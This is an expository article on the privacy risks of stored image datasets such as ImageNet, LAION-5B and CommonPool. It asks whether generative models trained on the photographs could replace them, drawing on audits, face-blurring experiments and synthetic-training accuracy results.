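# Privacy Risks of Stored Image Datasets and Whether Generative Models Can Replace Them

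## The proposal to keep a generative model and delete the photographs

An image dataset is a stored collection of pictures, usually labelled, that researchers use to train programs to recognise what a picture shows and to measure how well they do it. The best known is ImageNet, which contains photographs from the open web, many of which show people who never agreed to be included. One proposed remedy is for a dataset's holder to train a generative model, or generator, on the photographs. A generator learns from example images to produce new ones resembling them. The holder would then delete the photographs and keep or share only the generator or the images it produces.

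### ImageNet and why laboratories hold on to it

Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, set out to illustrate most of the nouns in WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms into concepts and arranges the concepts in a hierarchy. They searched for each concept's synonyms on several image search engines. Because an engine returns at most a thousand or so results per query, they also searched for variants, such as "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" for "whippet", and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced an average of more than 10,000 candidate images per concept, most of them wrong. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then voted on whether each candidate showed the concept. In a check of 80 concepts, 99.7% of the remaining images were correct. Neither the searching nor the voting involved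 contacting the photographers or the people in the photographs.

ImageNet grew from 3.2 million images in 2009 to 14,197,122 by August 2014, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). About 49,000 people in 167 countries labelled the images, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). When researchers say "ImageNet", they usually mean the subset that Russakovsky and colleagues fixed for an annual competition. It has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes, plus 50,000 images for validation and 100,000 for testing. Only three of the classes are categories of people, but many people appear in the pictures incidentally, as the maintainers acknowledged in a 2021 update on the ImageNet website.

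Laboratories keep ImageNet for two reasons. It is a benchmark, and new scores can be compared with old ones only if the models were tested on the same images; the 1,000 classes have not changed since 2012. It is also the usual material for pretraining, in which a practitioner trains a model on ImageNet before continuing on a smaller collection. Even privacy research relies on it. In *Differentially Private Diffusion Models Generate Useful Synthetic Images*, Ghalebikesabi, Berrada and colleagues (2023) pretrained their generators on a low-resolution version of ImageNet before turning to the images they treated as sensitive. Neither use has a natural end. The terms of access on ImageNet's download page restrict researchers to non-commercial research and education and let them share the data with colleagues who accept the same terms, but they do not require anyone to delete a copy.

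### Three kinds of generator

Every generator in common use turns random numbers into an image. Different types are trained differently, which affects how directly each photograph shapes the finished model.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks. The generator $G$ takes a list of random numbers $z$ and outputs an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $C$ takes an image, either a real photograph $x$ or one of the generator's, and outputs a score, near 1 for real and near 0 for generated. Chen, Cheung and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Generative Adversarial Networks with Model Inversion*, write the contest as

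$$\min_G \max_C \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log C(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - C(G(z)))].$$

Updates to the discriminator raise this quantity by making its scores more accurate, while updates to the generator lower it by producing images that the discriminator scores as more real. Chen and colleagues describe how training can fail: it may never converge, or it may end in mode collapse, where the generator produces only a narrow range of images.

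The generator in a GAN never receives a photograph, but this gives little privacy protection. The discriminator does receive the photographs, and its scores determine every change to the generator, so information about individual pictures can still reach the generator.

A diffusion model has a single network and a simpler task. Training takes a photograph $x_0$, picks a noise level $t$ at random and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$:

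$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon.$$

As $t$ grows, $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls, so $x_t$ goes from nearly the original photograph to nearly pure static. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and predicts the noise, and the training error is the squared difference between its prediction and $\epsilon$. To make a new image, the model starts from static and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time until a picture remains. The network trains directly on each photograph, many times. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues cite a standard model that took 800,000 training steps of 128 images each on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 tiny photographs, so it trained on each one about 2,000 times.

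An autoregressive image model treats a picture as a sequence, much as a language model treats a sentence. The pieces may be single pixels or codes that stand for small patches. For each position the network gives a probability to every possible next piece, given the pieces before it, and the probability of a whole image is the product

$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}).$$

Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the actual next piece of each photograph. To generate an image, the model samples the first piece, then samples each later piece given those before it.

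A diffusion or autoregressive model that could reproduce a training photograph perfectly would also score almost perfectly on it in training. The training objective alone does not distinguish learning what whippets look like from storing a photograph of one particular whippet.

Generators of all three kinds can take a class label or a text description as an extra input. The proposal needs this because a classifier cannot learn from pictures without labels. BigGAN, a large GAN trained on ImageNet, can produce an image of any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

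### From the photographs to a classifier

The idea of replacing training data with a generator goes back at least to *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay* (2017), which dealt with networks that lose old skills as they learn new ones. The usual solution is to store old examples and mix them into later training. The paper proposed training a GAN to imitate the old examples and mixing in its output instead, and gave privacy as one reason.

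Besnier, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *This dataset does not exist*, asked whether a classifier could learn from generated images alone. They also argued that a generator saves storage, since BigGAN takes 225 MB and ImageNet about 150 GB. Jahanian, Puig and colleagues (2021), in *Generative Models as a Data Source for Multiview Representation Learning*, asked whether datasets would still be needed if generators were good enough. They pointed out that generators are easier to store and share than datasets, and that generated images avoid some of the concerns about privacy and usage rights.

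The same paper describes a generator as "a compressed and organized copy of a dataset", which is in tension with the claim about privacy because the proposal is meant to get rid of copies. The compression is somewhat reassuring. BigGAN's 225 MB amounts to about 175 bytes for each of the 1.28 million training photographs, and an average original takes up well over 100,000 bytes, so the model cannot be holding all of them. But 225 MB is enough for nearly two thousand photographs at full size, so it is impossible to tell from file size alone whether the model holds any.

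Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the process as a pipeline in *SoK*, a survey with its own experiments. The holder trains a generator on the private photographs, either from scratch or starting from one already trained on other images. The holder then generates a synthetic dataset and trains a classifier on it. In one experiment, the private data were photographs of three kinds of skin cancer. For several of the methods they compared, they started with Stable Diffusion, a ready-made diffusion model, and trained it further on the photographs with the name of the disease as the text input. They generated three synthetic images for every real one, then trained a classifier on the synthetic images to tell the three diseases apart.

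A holder can release something at three points in this pipeline, and each release gives an attacker different material for membership inference, the attempt to tell whether a particular image was in the training data.

- **The generator.** An attacker who has the model itself can draw as many images as they like, test how closely it can reconstruct a given photograph, and examine its internal errors at each noise level.
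- **The synthetic images.** With a fixed set of images and no access to the generator, Chung and colleagues find only two of their five families of attack still workable. The attacker can check whether the synthetic images crowd unusually close to a given photograph, or train a program to separate likely members from non-members.
- **The classifier.** The attacker feeds in a photograph and looks for the unusual confidence that models often show on images from their training.

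In principle, releasing only a classifier trained on synthetic images is safer than releasing the images themselves. Anyone who holds the images could train the same classifier and attack it, so the classifier cannot reveal more than the images do, provided the real photographs played no part in training it. Measured attack results do not always match this ranking. On a set of chest X-rays, Chung and colleagues found that for certain methods sharing the images carried less risk than sharing the classifier. Most likely, the attacks on the images were weaker, so a failed attack does not prove that a release is safe.

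Releasing the generator saves storage because it is small and can supply endless images, but it also gives an attacker more to work with than releasing only the images. In the practical guide *How to DP-fy Your Data*, Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) prefer to release only the images and to erase the generator or restrict access to it. Their advice concerns images made under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result. Following it means storing a large set of images again, which loses the storage saved by replacing ImageNet with a 225 MB generator.

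### Keeping, sharing and publishing

The risk also depends on who the attacker is. A laboratory that simply stores a generator in place of its photographs is guarding against people who might get into its storage, such as an intruder or an unauthorized employee. That person would get everything on the disk, including the generator's weights, as well as any photographs left in a forgotten backup.

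Sharing means giving something to recipients the holder has chosen, usually under terms. The attacker is either a recipient who breaks the terms or someone who gets the file from a careless recipient. *DP-SAPF* (2026), a paper on generating private images, assumes this kind of situation, in which providers hold sensitive images, such as medical ones, and attackers draw inferences from the synthetic images that replaced them. The provider may keep the originals, as a hospital must if its doctors still need them. Sharing synthetic images still helps, because fewer people see the real scans.

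A holder who publishes a model can no longer choose who receives it. Anyone can attack it at any later date, using any other information they can find. *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic* (2025) describes how researchers in 2007 matched "anonymized" film ratings released by Netflix against public data and uncovered people's viewing histories. The holder can instead keep the model on a server and let outsiders request samples. The same paper considers an attacker with only that access and finds that the clusters in the generated records still expose the structure of the training data.

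The attacker's prior knowledge matters as much. Chung and colleagues distinguish attackers with no outside data, attackers with similar data from elsewhere, and attackers who already hold some of the training images, and run their tests under the last and harshest assumption. That assumption is true for ImageNet, since its training photographs are available to download.

### The argument in four premises

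Put as an argument, the proposal runs as follows.

1. The stored photographs expose the people in them.
2. A generator trained on the photographs preserves what their users need.
3. The generator, or whatever the holder releases from it, does not reveal who was in the photographs.
4. The holder does in fact delete the originals.

If all four conditions hold, replacing the photographs with a generator removes the privacy risk with little harm to research. The following sections test each condition.

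Premises 2 and 3 are not independent. A generator that could reproduce its whole training set would satisfy premise 2 and fail premise 3, while one that had learned nothing from the photographs would do the reverse. The proposal therefore needs evidence that the same generator is both useful and private on the same photographs, not just that some generators are useful and some are private.

Most expert doubt concerns premise 3. Ponomareva and colleagues call the belief that synthetic data is inherently private "a common and dangerous misconception", and Ghalebikesabi and colleagues cite earlier work that found memorisation in both GANs and diffusion models.

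Premise 4 gets less attention, perhaps because it looks like a routine step. Chen and colleagues mention only in passing that a curator who has released a synthetic version "may delete the original data". A hospital that shares synthetic scans can do some good without deleting the originals, but a laboratory that keeps a generator for its own use gains no privacy while it still has the photographs. ImageNet is a harder case because no single holder could delete every copy, and nobody has a list of the private ones. Besides the official download, there are copies on Kaggle, a data science site, and on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, where visitors need only give contact details and accept the terms.

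## Identifiable people in stored image datasets

The proposal's first premise is that stored photographs expose the people in them. A person is identifiable if a viewer can single them out from an image, either alone or combined with other available information. That information may be in the caption, in the image file or on a social media page that the dataset's holder has never seen, so nobody can tell from a photograph alone that the person in it can't be identified. Data protection law has its own definitions, which a later section covers.

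### How a picture gives someone away

The most direct way to identify someone in a stored image is by their face, and search engines that find other pictures of the same face have made this easy. In *Large image datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) ran reverse image searches on ImageNet photographs taken without the subject's consent, many of them at beaches. They easily identified the people, most of them women, and found teachers, medical professionals and professors among them. They published no count, for fear of drawing attention to the victims, so their result shows that identification is possible but not how often it succeeds.

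Hiding a person's face does not always prevent identification. Yang, Yau and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* that both people and programs may still recognise someone from cues such as height and clothing. Text in the image, such as a legible name badge, can also identify a person whose face is blurred or out of view. *Seeing Without Exposing* (2026), a benchmark of 32,491 images, covers 22 kinds of private content, including faces, names, home addresses, licence plates, student cards, signatures and landmarks.

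Cameras can store the time, the coordinates and the owner's name in an image file, where someone looking only at the photograph will not see them. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes a photograph of a two-year-old Brazilian girl touching her newborn sister's fingers. Its caption and embedded data give both children's names and the exact location of the hospital.

Details that do not identify a person on their own can do so in combination. *Privacy in Image Datasets* (Lohanimit, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that gender, date of birth and postal code are enough to identify 87% of people in the United States.

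### The bystanders in ImageNet

Three of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player). The other 997 are mostly animals and objects, but people also appear in those images, wearing the objects, playing them or standing beside them. To find every face in 1,431,093 ImageNet images, Yang and colleagues ran Amazon's face detector, Rekognition, then paid workers on Mechanical Turk to correct its boxes and add boxes for faces it had missed. They found 562,626 faces in 243,198 images, or 17% of the images.

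Faces appear in 59% of the pictures of clothing and 48% of those of musical instruments, but in fewer than 2% of the pictures of birds. In 106 classes, more than half of the images contain a face.

These face counts can overstate or understate the number of identifiable people. They include faces too small to recognise, such as some in stadium crowds, and may count the same person more than once. They also leave out people with their backs to the camera, though a neighbour might recognise one of them by their coat.

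Prabhu and Birhane had earlier reported a much lower figure of 83,436 training and validation images with people in them, or about 6%. They used different software and had no workers checking each box. The gap is a reason to be careful with any count from a single automatic detector.

They also searched for the worst cases, using software estimates of age, gender and nudity to narrow the search and then checking candidate images by hand. They found 62 images that were pornographic, voyeuristic or taken up women's skirts, in five classes that include bikini and miniskirt. These images are a tiny share of ImageNet, but the people in them have the most to lose if someone identifies them, and the class labels show a searcher which folders to look in.

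Bystanders appear even in image datasets of machinery. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026) consists of 328,239 images of data-centre hardware, and an automatic privacy check flagged 3,557 of them.

### Audits of datasets scraped from the web

The largest image datasets are hundreds or thousands of times the size of ImageNet, and nobody has looked at most of their contents. They usually consist of links and captions. Each user runs a script that downloads the pictures from their original sites and stores a copy.

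DataComp CommonPool, released in 2023, has 12.8 billion such entries, and users have downloaded it more than two million times. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited a random sample of 12.8 million entries, 0.1% of the dataset. They ran software that reads text in images, and used Presidio, a Microsoft tool that flags names and identity numbers. Because Presidio raised many false alarms, they counted only what they confirmed by eye. They found credit cards with the holder's name and security code, driver's licences, passports, and a photograph of an unconscious child in a hospital bed whose caption gave the child's full name and condition.

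The auditors counted résumés most carefully. A keyword search produced 3,634 downloadable images, of which 805 were legible résumés or cover letters that were not obviously fake. For 168 of these, the auditors found an online profile or news article with the same name and at least three other matching details, such as a city, a job title or a graduation year. Some of the 168 listed a disability, a religion or the birth dates of the writer's children. Scaled up to the full collection, this gives an estimate of 136,000 to 200,000 résumés that anyone could trace to a person in the same way. The true number is probably higher, since the search covered only English and missed anyone without a public profile.

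About 102,000 images in the sample had a location tag in their metadata. Hong and colleagues re-read the tags of 5,000 of these images and found exact coordinates in 28.6%. About 6% of the images with exact coordinates also included a full name. If the rest of CommonPool is similar, about 29 million of its images contain the exact coordinates where they were taken.

Stable Diffusion was trained partly on LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion links and captions from the German nonprofit LAION. Human Rights Watch searched the dataset for children and reported 170 photographs from Brazil and 190 from Australia. By September 2024 it had found 358 Brazilian and 362 Australian children, according to Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024). It had reviewed less than 0.0001% of the dataset, or fewer than 6,000 images. The CommonPool audit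 used a random sample to estimate a total for the whole dataset, but Human Rights Watch did not, so its figures show only that such pictures are present and not hard to find.

Lohanimit and colleagues searched LAION-400M, an earlier collection of 400 million images, for pregnancy ultrasound scans, which can expose people's identities without showing their faces. They trained a classifier to recognise the scans and ran it over the whole set. It found 1,364 candidates, of which 833 remained after they removed duplicates and checked the rest by hand. Text-reading software then picked out 677 names, places, dates and phone numbers. At least one of these appeared in 191 images, and 86 of those contained more than one type. Baby-shower invitations were a particular problem because they say who is expecting and where and when to come. In a check of 200 images, the software caught only 35% of the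 names that human readers found.

### What can happen to the people in the pictures

Identification is the first harm, and it is serious for some people. Prabhu and Birhane give the example of a sex worker in a country that criminalises sex work, where they expect identification to lead to blackmail. Their own search needed no special skill, and they point out that face search engines sell the same service for a small fee.

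The best-documented reuse of these datasets is for face recognition. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) recounts that in 2014 researchers recorded people walking past eight cameras on the campus of Duke University, without their consent, and released the video as DukeMTMC. The dataset was meant to help programs follow a person from one camera to the next. *A Duke study recorded thousands of students' faces* (Satisky, 2019), an article in the student newspaper, reported that the footage had become part of a worldwide supply of data for biometric surveillance. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of faces of well-known people, was also reused. Biometric Update, a trade news site, notes that numerous face recognition companies cited it in their research, and that the technology writer Adam Greenfield, whose face is in the dataset, objected publicly.

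Terms of use have done little to prevent this. According to *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020), companies obtained MegaFace, another face collection, even though 69% of its images had licences that prohibit commercial use.

A data breach matters less for ImageNet, because anyone who accepts the terms can download it. It matters a great deal for a hospital's scans, or for a company's filtered copy of CommonPool that still contains credit cards. Hong and colleagues add that such a company often could not warn the people affected, because it would have their pictures and documents but no way to contact them.

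People also have no practical way to withdraw. To ask for removal, they must first know that they are in the dataset. When one person found their own medical records in LAION-5B and asked for their removal, a member of the LAION team replied that this was the responsibility of the website hosting them, because LAION hosts no images. Hong and colleagues traced a military document showing a social security number to a social media account in its owner's name, but CommonPool had picked it up from a different site that held another copy, so deleting the original post would not have removed the document from the dataset.

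Sexually explicit AI fakes often come up in this debate, but they have a weaker link to the datasets. Alongside its findings on LAION-5B, Human Rights Watch describes reports from at least 85 Brazilian girls that classmates had used AI tools to make such fakes of them. The classmates took the photographs from the girls' social media profiles. Training on pictures of children may have made the tools better at producing these images, but removing these girls' photographs from the dataset would not have protected them.

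### The objection that the photographs were already public

Most photographs in web datasets were online before anyone collected them. One could argue that a dataset exposes nobody any further by including a picture that strangers could already find. LAION made a version of this argument to Human Rights Watch, saying that the most effective way to protect children is for them and their guardians to take the pictures off the internet. Privacy researchers who treat ImageNet as public data rely on a similar assumption.

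The objection is partly right. About 113,000 entries in the CommonPool sample name a celebrity, and one more copy of a film star's portrait does the star very little harm. Abusers can also take pictures directly from the web, which deleting training datasets would not prevent. Human Rights Watch's *Australia School Photos Scraped for AI-Fueled Image Misuse* (2026) says that Australia's online safety regulator received more than 100 reports between January and March 2026 about anonymous accounts targeting schools and their staff with pictures from the schools' own websites and social media pages.

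The usual reply draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. On this view, privacy depends on whether information moves in ways that fit the expectations of the setting where people shared it, and depends little on whether the information is called "public" or "private". Expectant parents who post a scan for friends and relatives have accepted that audience, but not a company that trains image generators on it. Hong and colleagues add the legal idea of practical obscurity, which holds that people keep some protection when facts about them are technically open but scattered and hard to find, and that gathering those facts in one place removes it.

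The audits contain cases that fit these points. Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) describes a picture of two boys, aged three and four, with a caption in LAION-5B that gives their full names, their ages and the name of their preschool in Perth. The organisation could not find this information elsewhere on the internet. Another image came from a YouTube video that its creator had set to "unlisted", which keeps it out of the site's search results.

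Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* describes a girl who agreed to appear in a dental journal and whose photograph then spread through a dataset on Kaggle. Kaggle removed the dataset after the journal complained about copyright. The removal did not depend on her privacy, and a copyright complaint would not have helped a patient whose photograph had a permissive licence. Prabhu and Birhane make the same point about Creative Commons licences, which many dataset builders treat as permission. Those licences waive some of the photographer's copyright but do not establish whether the person in the photograph consented to anything.

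Pictures can also stop being public. When Hong and colleagues downloaded their sample in April 2025, 21.4% of the links failed, though all had worked when the curators built the dataset two years earlier. Many of the sites had closed. But in 19% of the failures the server denied access, and one site that supplied 0.4% of CommonPool, or about 50 million images, now shows a login page. Anyone who downloaded the dataset in 2023 may still have those pictures.

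The objection therefore holds for images that are famous or easy to find, but not for those that were obscure or restricted, or that their owners have since taken down. Deleting the stored copy would do the most good for images that were taken down, because it may be the only copy left. The objection also does not apply to footage like DukeMTMC's, which was not on the web until researchers put it there.

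### Blurring the faces

If faces are the problem, a dataset holder could hide them and keep the rest of each image. Yang and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, using face boxes they had collected to make one version with the faces blurred and another with a plain grey patch over each face. They trained 15 standard image classifiers three times each on the originals and on each altered version, and tested every model on the same kind of images it had trained on.

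Accuracy fell slightly every time. Top-1 accuracy counts only the model's first guess, while top-5 accuracy, ImageNet's official measure, accepts the right class anywhere among the five best guesses. Blurring lowered top-1 accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points and top-5 accuracy by 0.4 points. The paper reports an overall loss of at most 1.0%. This is true of blurring on both measures, but the grey patches lowered top-1 accuracy by up to 1.2 points in two models.

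The average hides some larger losses in classes where the object sits on or near the face. All of these are top-5 figures.

| Class | Share of the object that faces cover | Accuracy lost to blurring (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonica | 29.1% | 8.9 |
| Mask | 24.8% | 8.7 |
| Snorkel | 30.5% | 6.0 |

Some large changes in top-1 accuracy mean little. Accuracy fell 12.8 points for Eskimo dogs and rose 16.9 points for Siberian huskies, although few pictures of either breed contain a human face. The two breeds look so alike that the models' predictions between them are almost arbitrary, and retraining shifted those predictions toward huskies.

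Blurring or covering images hardly affected ImageNet's other main use, pretraining. Models pretrained on the altered images did about as well as those pretrained on the originals at recognising objects and scenes and at locating objects in a picture. Results were more mixed for describing faces, with some models doing better after pretraining on blurred images and some worse.

A laboratory that wants to expose fewer people can already blur the faces in its images and lose less than a percentage point of accuracy on average. A generative model that lowers accuracy by more than that has to protect privacy better than blurring does to be worth using.

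People could well remain identifiable after their faces are blurred, because blurring offers no formal guarantee of privacy, as Yang and colleagues note. Clothing, surroundings and writing remain visible, and captions remain too. Hong and colleagues found CommonPool entries where the face was blurred but the text beside it still named the person and the event.

Automatic detectors also miss faces. By default, CommonPool's download script blurs only the faces its detector found. Hong and colleagues ran Rekognition on 100,000 random images from the dataset. In 1,445 of them, it found a face where CommonPool's detector had found none, and the researchers confirmed by eye that 854 contained real human faces. That implies 100 to 119 million images with unblurred faces in the full set. Most of these faces cover less than 400 square pixels, about 20 by 20, and would be hard to recognise. But 52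 of the 854 images came with a name and 155 with a location.

Smaller datasets with more careful owners do better, but not perfectly. A manual check of *E-Waste-Bench* found that the blurring had caught 91.8% of what it should have.

Another weakness of CommonPool's approach is that any user can switch off the face blurring, and the boxes the script uses to place the blur also show where the faces are.

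### Withdrawing a dataset

The more drastic remedy is to stop distributing the dataset. The creators of DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M did this in 2019 after an investigation by Harvey and LaPlace. The creators of Tiny Images, a set of 79 million small pictures, later withdrew it after Prabhu and Birhane found racial slurs among its labels.

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, listed the datasets and models that others had built from the two withdrawn datasets and from a third face collection, Labeled Faces in the Wild. They then gathered the papers that cited any of them and read a sample of 946 to see which had used the data. They found the following for the two withdrawn datasets.

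| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original files | Still on Academic Torrents and Archive.org | No remaining copy found |
| Derived datasets with the original images | 5 still available | 2 still available |
| Models trained on the images | In 20 public code repositories | None found |
| Uses in papers published in 2020, within a 20% sample | 54 | 73 |

The sample covered about a fifth of the citing papers, so the full numbers for 2020 are probably near 270 and 365. DukeMTMC is the more instructive case because the original files seem to have been successfully withdrawn, yet researchers kept using the data, mostly through derived versions. An earlier count by CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, found 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data, at least 116 of them through a derived dataset.

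Peng and colleagues blame the creators' silence as well as the copies. Microsoft told a journalist that it had taken MS-Celeb-1M down "because the research challenge is over", and the website gave no reason. A researcher who came across a copy had no way to know that anyone considered it harmful. The licence, which prohibited redistribution, disappeared with the website. Of 21 repositories that offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, only three kept the restriction to non-commercial research.

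There is some evidence that use of MS-Celeb-1M has since declined. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four GitHub projects that used it in December 2022. But it relied on Google searches for the dataset's name, which would miss projects that did not name it, so the method may explain part of the drop from 21 to four.

Copies of other withdrawn datasets are still in use. *Picture the Epsilon* (2026), a paper about protecting people's identities in pictures, used images from VGGFace2, a face dataset whose creators retracted it after the same investigation. The images came from a public repository that offered them under a Creative Commons licence.

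Removing individual pictures has the same limit. LAION's next release left out the photographs that Human Rights Watch had reported, and Human Rights Watch confirmed that they were gone. The removal did not affect copies of the earlier version that people had already downloaded, or models already trained on it.

Withdrawal also has a drawback, because outsiders can audit only the datasets they can obtain. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), an early critique of LAION-400M, argues that closing a dataset after an audit is often a step backwards, and calls for a stricter licence instead. Human Rights Watch could search LAION-5B only because it was open, and outsiders cannot search companies' private collections. Replacing a dataset with a generative model would also prevent audits, because the proposal requires the holder to delete the photographs, and no auditor could then check who was in them.

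## What generated images must do to replace the originals

Premise 2 of the proposal is that a generator trained on the photographs preserves what users of the photographs need. Most users need them to train classifiers, so the obvious test is to train a classifier on generated images and measure how well it recognises real ones. Researchers have run this test on ImageNet since 2019, mostly without privacy protection. Adding that protection would lower the scores further.

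### Why a good FID does not mean good training images

The usual score for generated images is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. A researcher runs the real and the generated images through Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and records the numbers in one of its last layers, so that each image becomes a list of features. FID compares the average features $\mu$ of the two collections and their covariances $\Sigma$, which describe how the features vary together:

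$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

With a single feature this reduces to $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Lower is better.

Downstream accuracy is how accurately a classifier trained only on synthetic images classifies real test images. In *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) replaced every ImageNet training photograph with a generated image of the same class. They trained a standard classifier, ResNet-50, on the generated images and tested it on the real validation photographs.

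FID ignores labels. If a generator drew greyhounds when asked for whippets and whippets when asked for greyhounds, its FID would not change, but a classifier trained on its images would learn the wrong label for each breed. FID also pools all 1,000 classes into one average and one covariance, so failures in a few classes barely affect the score. When Ravuri and Vinyals trained a classifier on images from BigGAN-deep, a version of BigGAN, it recognised none of the real validation photographs of balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners or spatulas.

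The two scores agree little in the results, which are sorted here by FID. VQ-VAE-2 is an autoregressive model that generates codes for image patches. BigGAN-deep has a setting that improves image quality by reducing variety.

| Training images | FID | Top-1 accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 2.47 | 73.09% |
| BigGAN-deep, less varied | 7.42 | 39.07% |
| Real photographs, compressed and restored by VQ-VAE-2 | 8.69 | 69.90% |
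| BigGAN-deep, more varied | 11.78 | 42.65% |
| New images from VQ-VAE-2 | 38.05 | 54.83% |

The restored photographs look almost identical to the originals, and a classifier trained on them is far more accurate than one trained on BigGAN-deep's images. Yet the BigGAN-deep images have the better FID, even though they are less varied. Across BigGAN-deep's settings, the correlation between FID and classifier accuracy was only 0.16.

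*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) also gives a theoretical reason for caution. It proves that when some real images fall outside the range a generator covers, a flexible enough classifier can be nearly perfect on the synthetic images and nearly always wrong on those real ones, even if the real and synthetic collections are arbitrarily close in Wasserstein distance. FID belongs to the same family of distances.

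Ravuri and Vinyals point out that a generator that had memorised its training set would score as well on downstream accuracy as the original photographs. High downstream accuracy is therefore no evidence for premise 3.

### Replacing the photographs and adding to them

Sariyildiz, Alahari and colleagues (2022), in *Fake it till you make it*, prompted the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion with the names and dictionary definitions of ImageNet's classes and generated as many images per class as the original dataset has. Class names alone could be ambiguous. "Papillon" produced butterflies, but in ImageNet it is a breed of dog. A classifier trained on the full synthetic set reached 42.9% top-1 accuracy, against 76.1% to 80.1% for classifiers trained on the photographs.

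Adding more synthetic images improved accuracy up to a point. On a 100-class subset, a synthetic set the size of the original gave 64.8% accuracy, one ten times as large gave 72.4%, and one fifty times as large gave 73.3%. The real photographs gave 87.4%.

Generated images worked much better for pretraining. Sariyildiz and colleagues froze the trained network and fitted a simple classifier on top of it with real photographs from each of ten other datasets. The network trained on synthetic images averaged 68.4% accuracy, and the two trained on ImageNet averaged 65.7% and 66.5%. Generated images may therefore already be able to replace ImageNet for pretraining, one of its two main uses. But Stable Diffusion, which made the images, was trained on some two billion web pictures. That probably explains part of the advantage, and those pictures pose privacy risks of their own.

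The best full replacement of ImageNet among these studies came from a generator trained on ImageNet itself. Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*, fine-tuned Imagen, Google's text-to-image diffusion model, on the ImageNet photographs. The fine-tuned model achieved an FID of 1.76, a record at the time, but a ResNet-50 trained on its images reached only 64.96% accuracy. Generating the images at a higher resolution and then shrinking them raised accuracy to 69.24%, compared with 73.09% when training on the photographs.

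That gap of about four points was the smallest among the twelve classifier set-ups Azizi and colleagues trained. The other eleven, most of them stronger, lost between 6.2 and 8.4 points when synthetic images replaced the real ones. By comparison, blurring every face in ImageNet lowers accuracy by 0.7 points.

The paper's title refers to a different experiment, in which synthetic images were added to the photographs instead of replacing them. Adding 1.2 million synthetic images to the 1.2 million real ones raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.39% to 78.17%. The gain shrank as more were added. It was gone at four synthetic images for every real one, and at nine the classifier was 2.7 points worse than with photographs alone. In 2019, Ravuri and Vinyals had gained only about 0.2%, and only with BigGAN-deep's least varied images.

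Many claims that synthetic data "improves" classifiers rest on experiments of this kind, so they do not apply to a holder who intends to delete the originals.

### Newer generators make worse training sets

*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, CVPR 2026) found that, for ready-made text-to-image models, the accuracy gap between classifiers trained on generated images and those trained on real ones has widened as generators improved. The researchers took 200 ImageNet classes and had each of thirteen openly available models, released between 2022 and 2025, generate 500 images per class from the class name. They trained a ResNet-50 on each set and tested it on real photographs and on new images from the same generator. Training on real photographs gave 73.0% accuracy.

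| Generator | Released | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on its own images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | October 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | February 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Flux-dev | August 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2 | January 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | August 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The decline is less steady than the paper's phrase "consistently declines" suggests. Two Stable Diffusion models from 2023 scored 30.5%, below their 2024 successor. But no later model matched the 2022 model, and the same downward trend appeared when the researchers trained programs to locate or outline objects.

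Adamkiewicz and colleagues tested several possible causes of the gap between classifiers trained on synthetic images and those trained on real ones. To separate shape from texture, they converted images to depth maps, which keep shapes and discard colour and surface texture. Classifiers trained on synthetic depth maps came closer to the real-data score. Classifiers that saw only 9-by-9-pixel patches, and so had to rely on texture, fell further behind. The gap was also larger for fine detail than for broad areas of light and dark.

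Part of this loss comes from the compression step that many of these models share. When the researchers compressed and restored real photographs using three models' compressors, accuracy fell from 73.0% to between 69.7% and 70.6%. Accuracy fell about as much with photographs restored by VQ-VAE-2 in 2019, so a generator of this type may lose about three points from compression alone.

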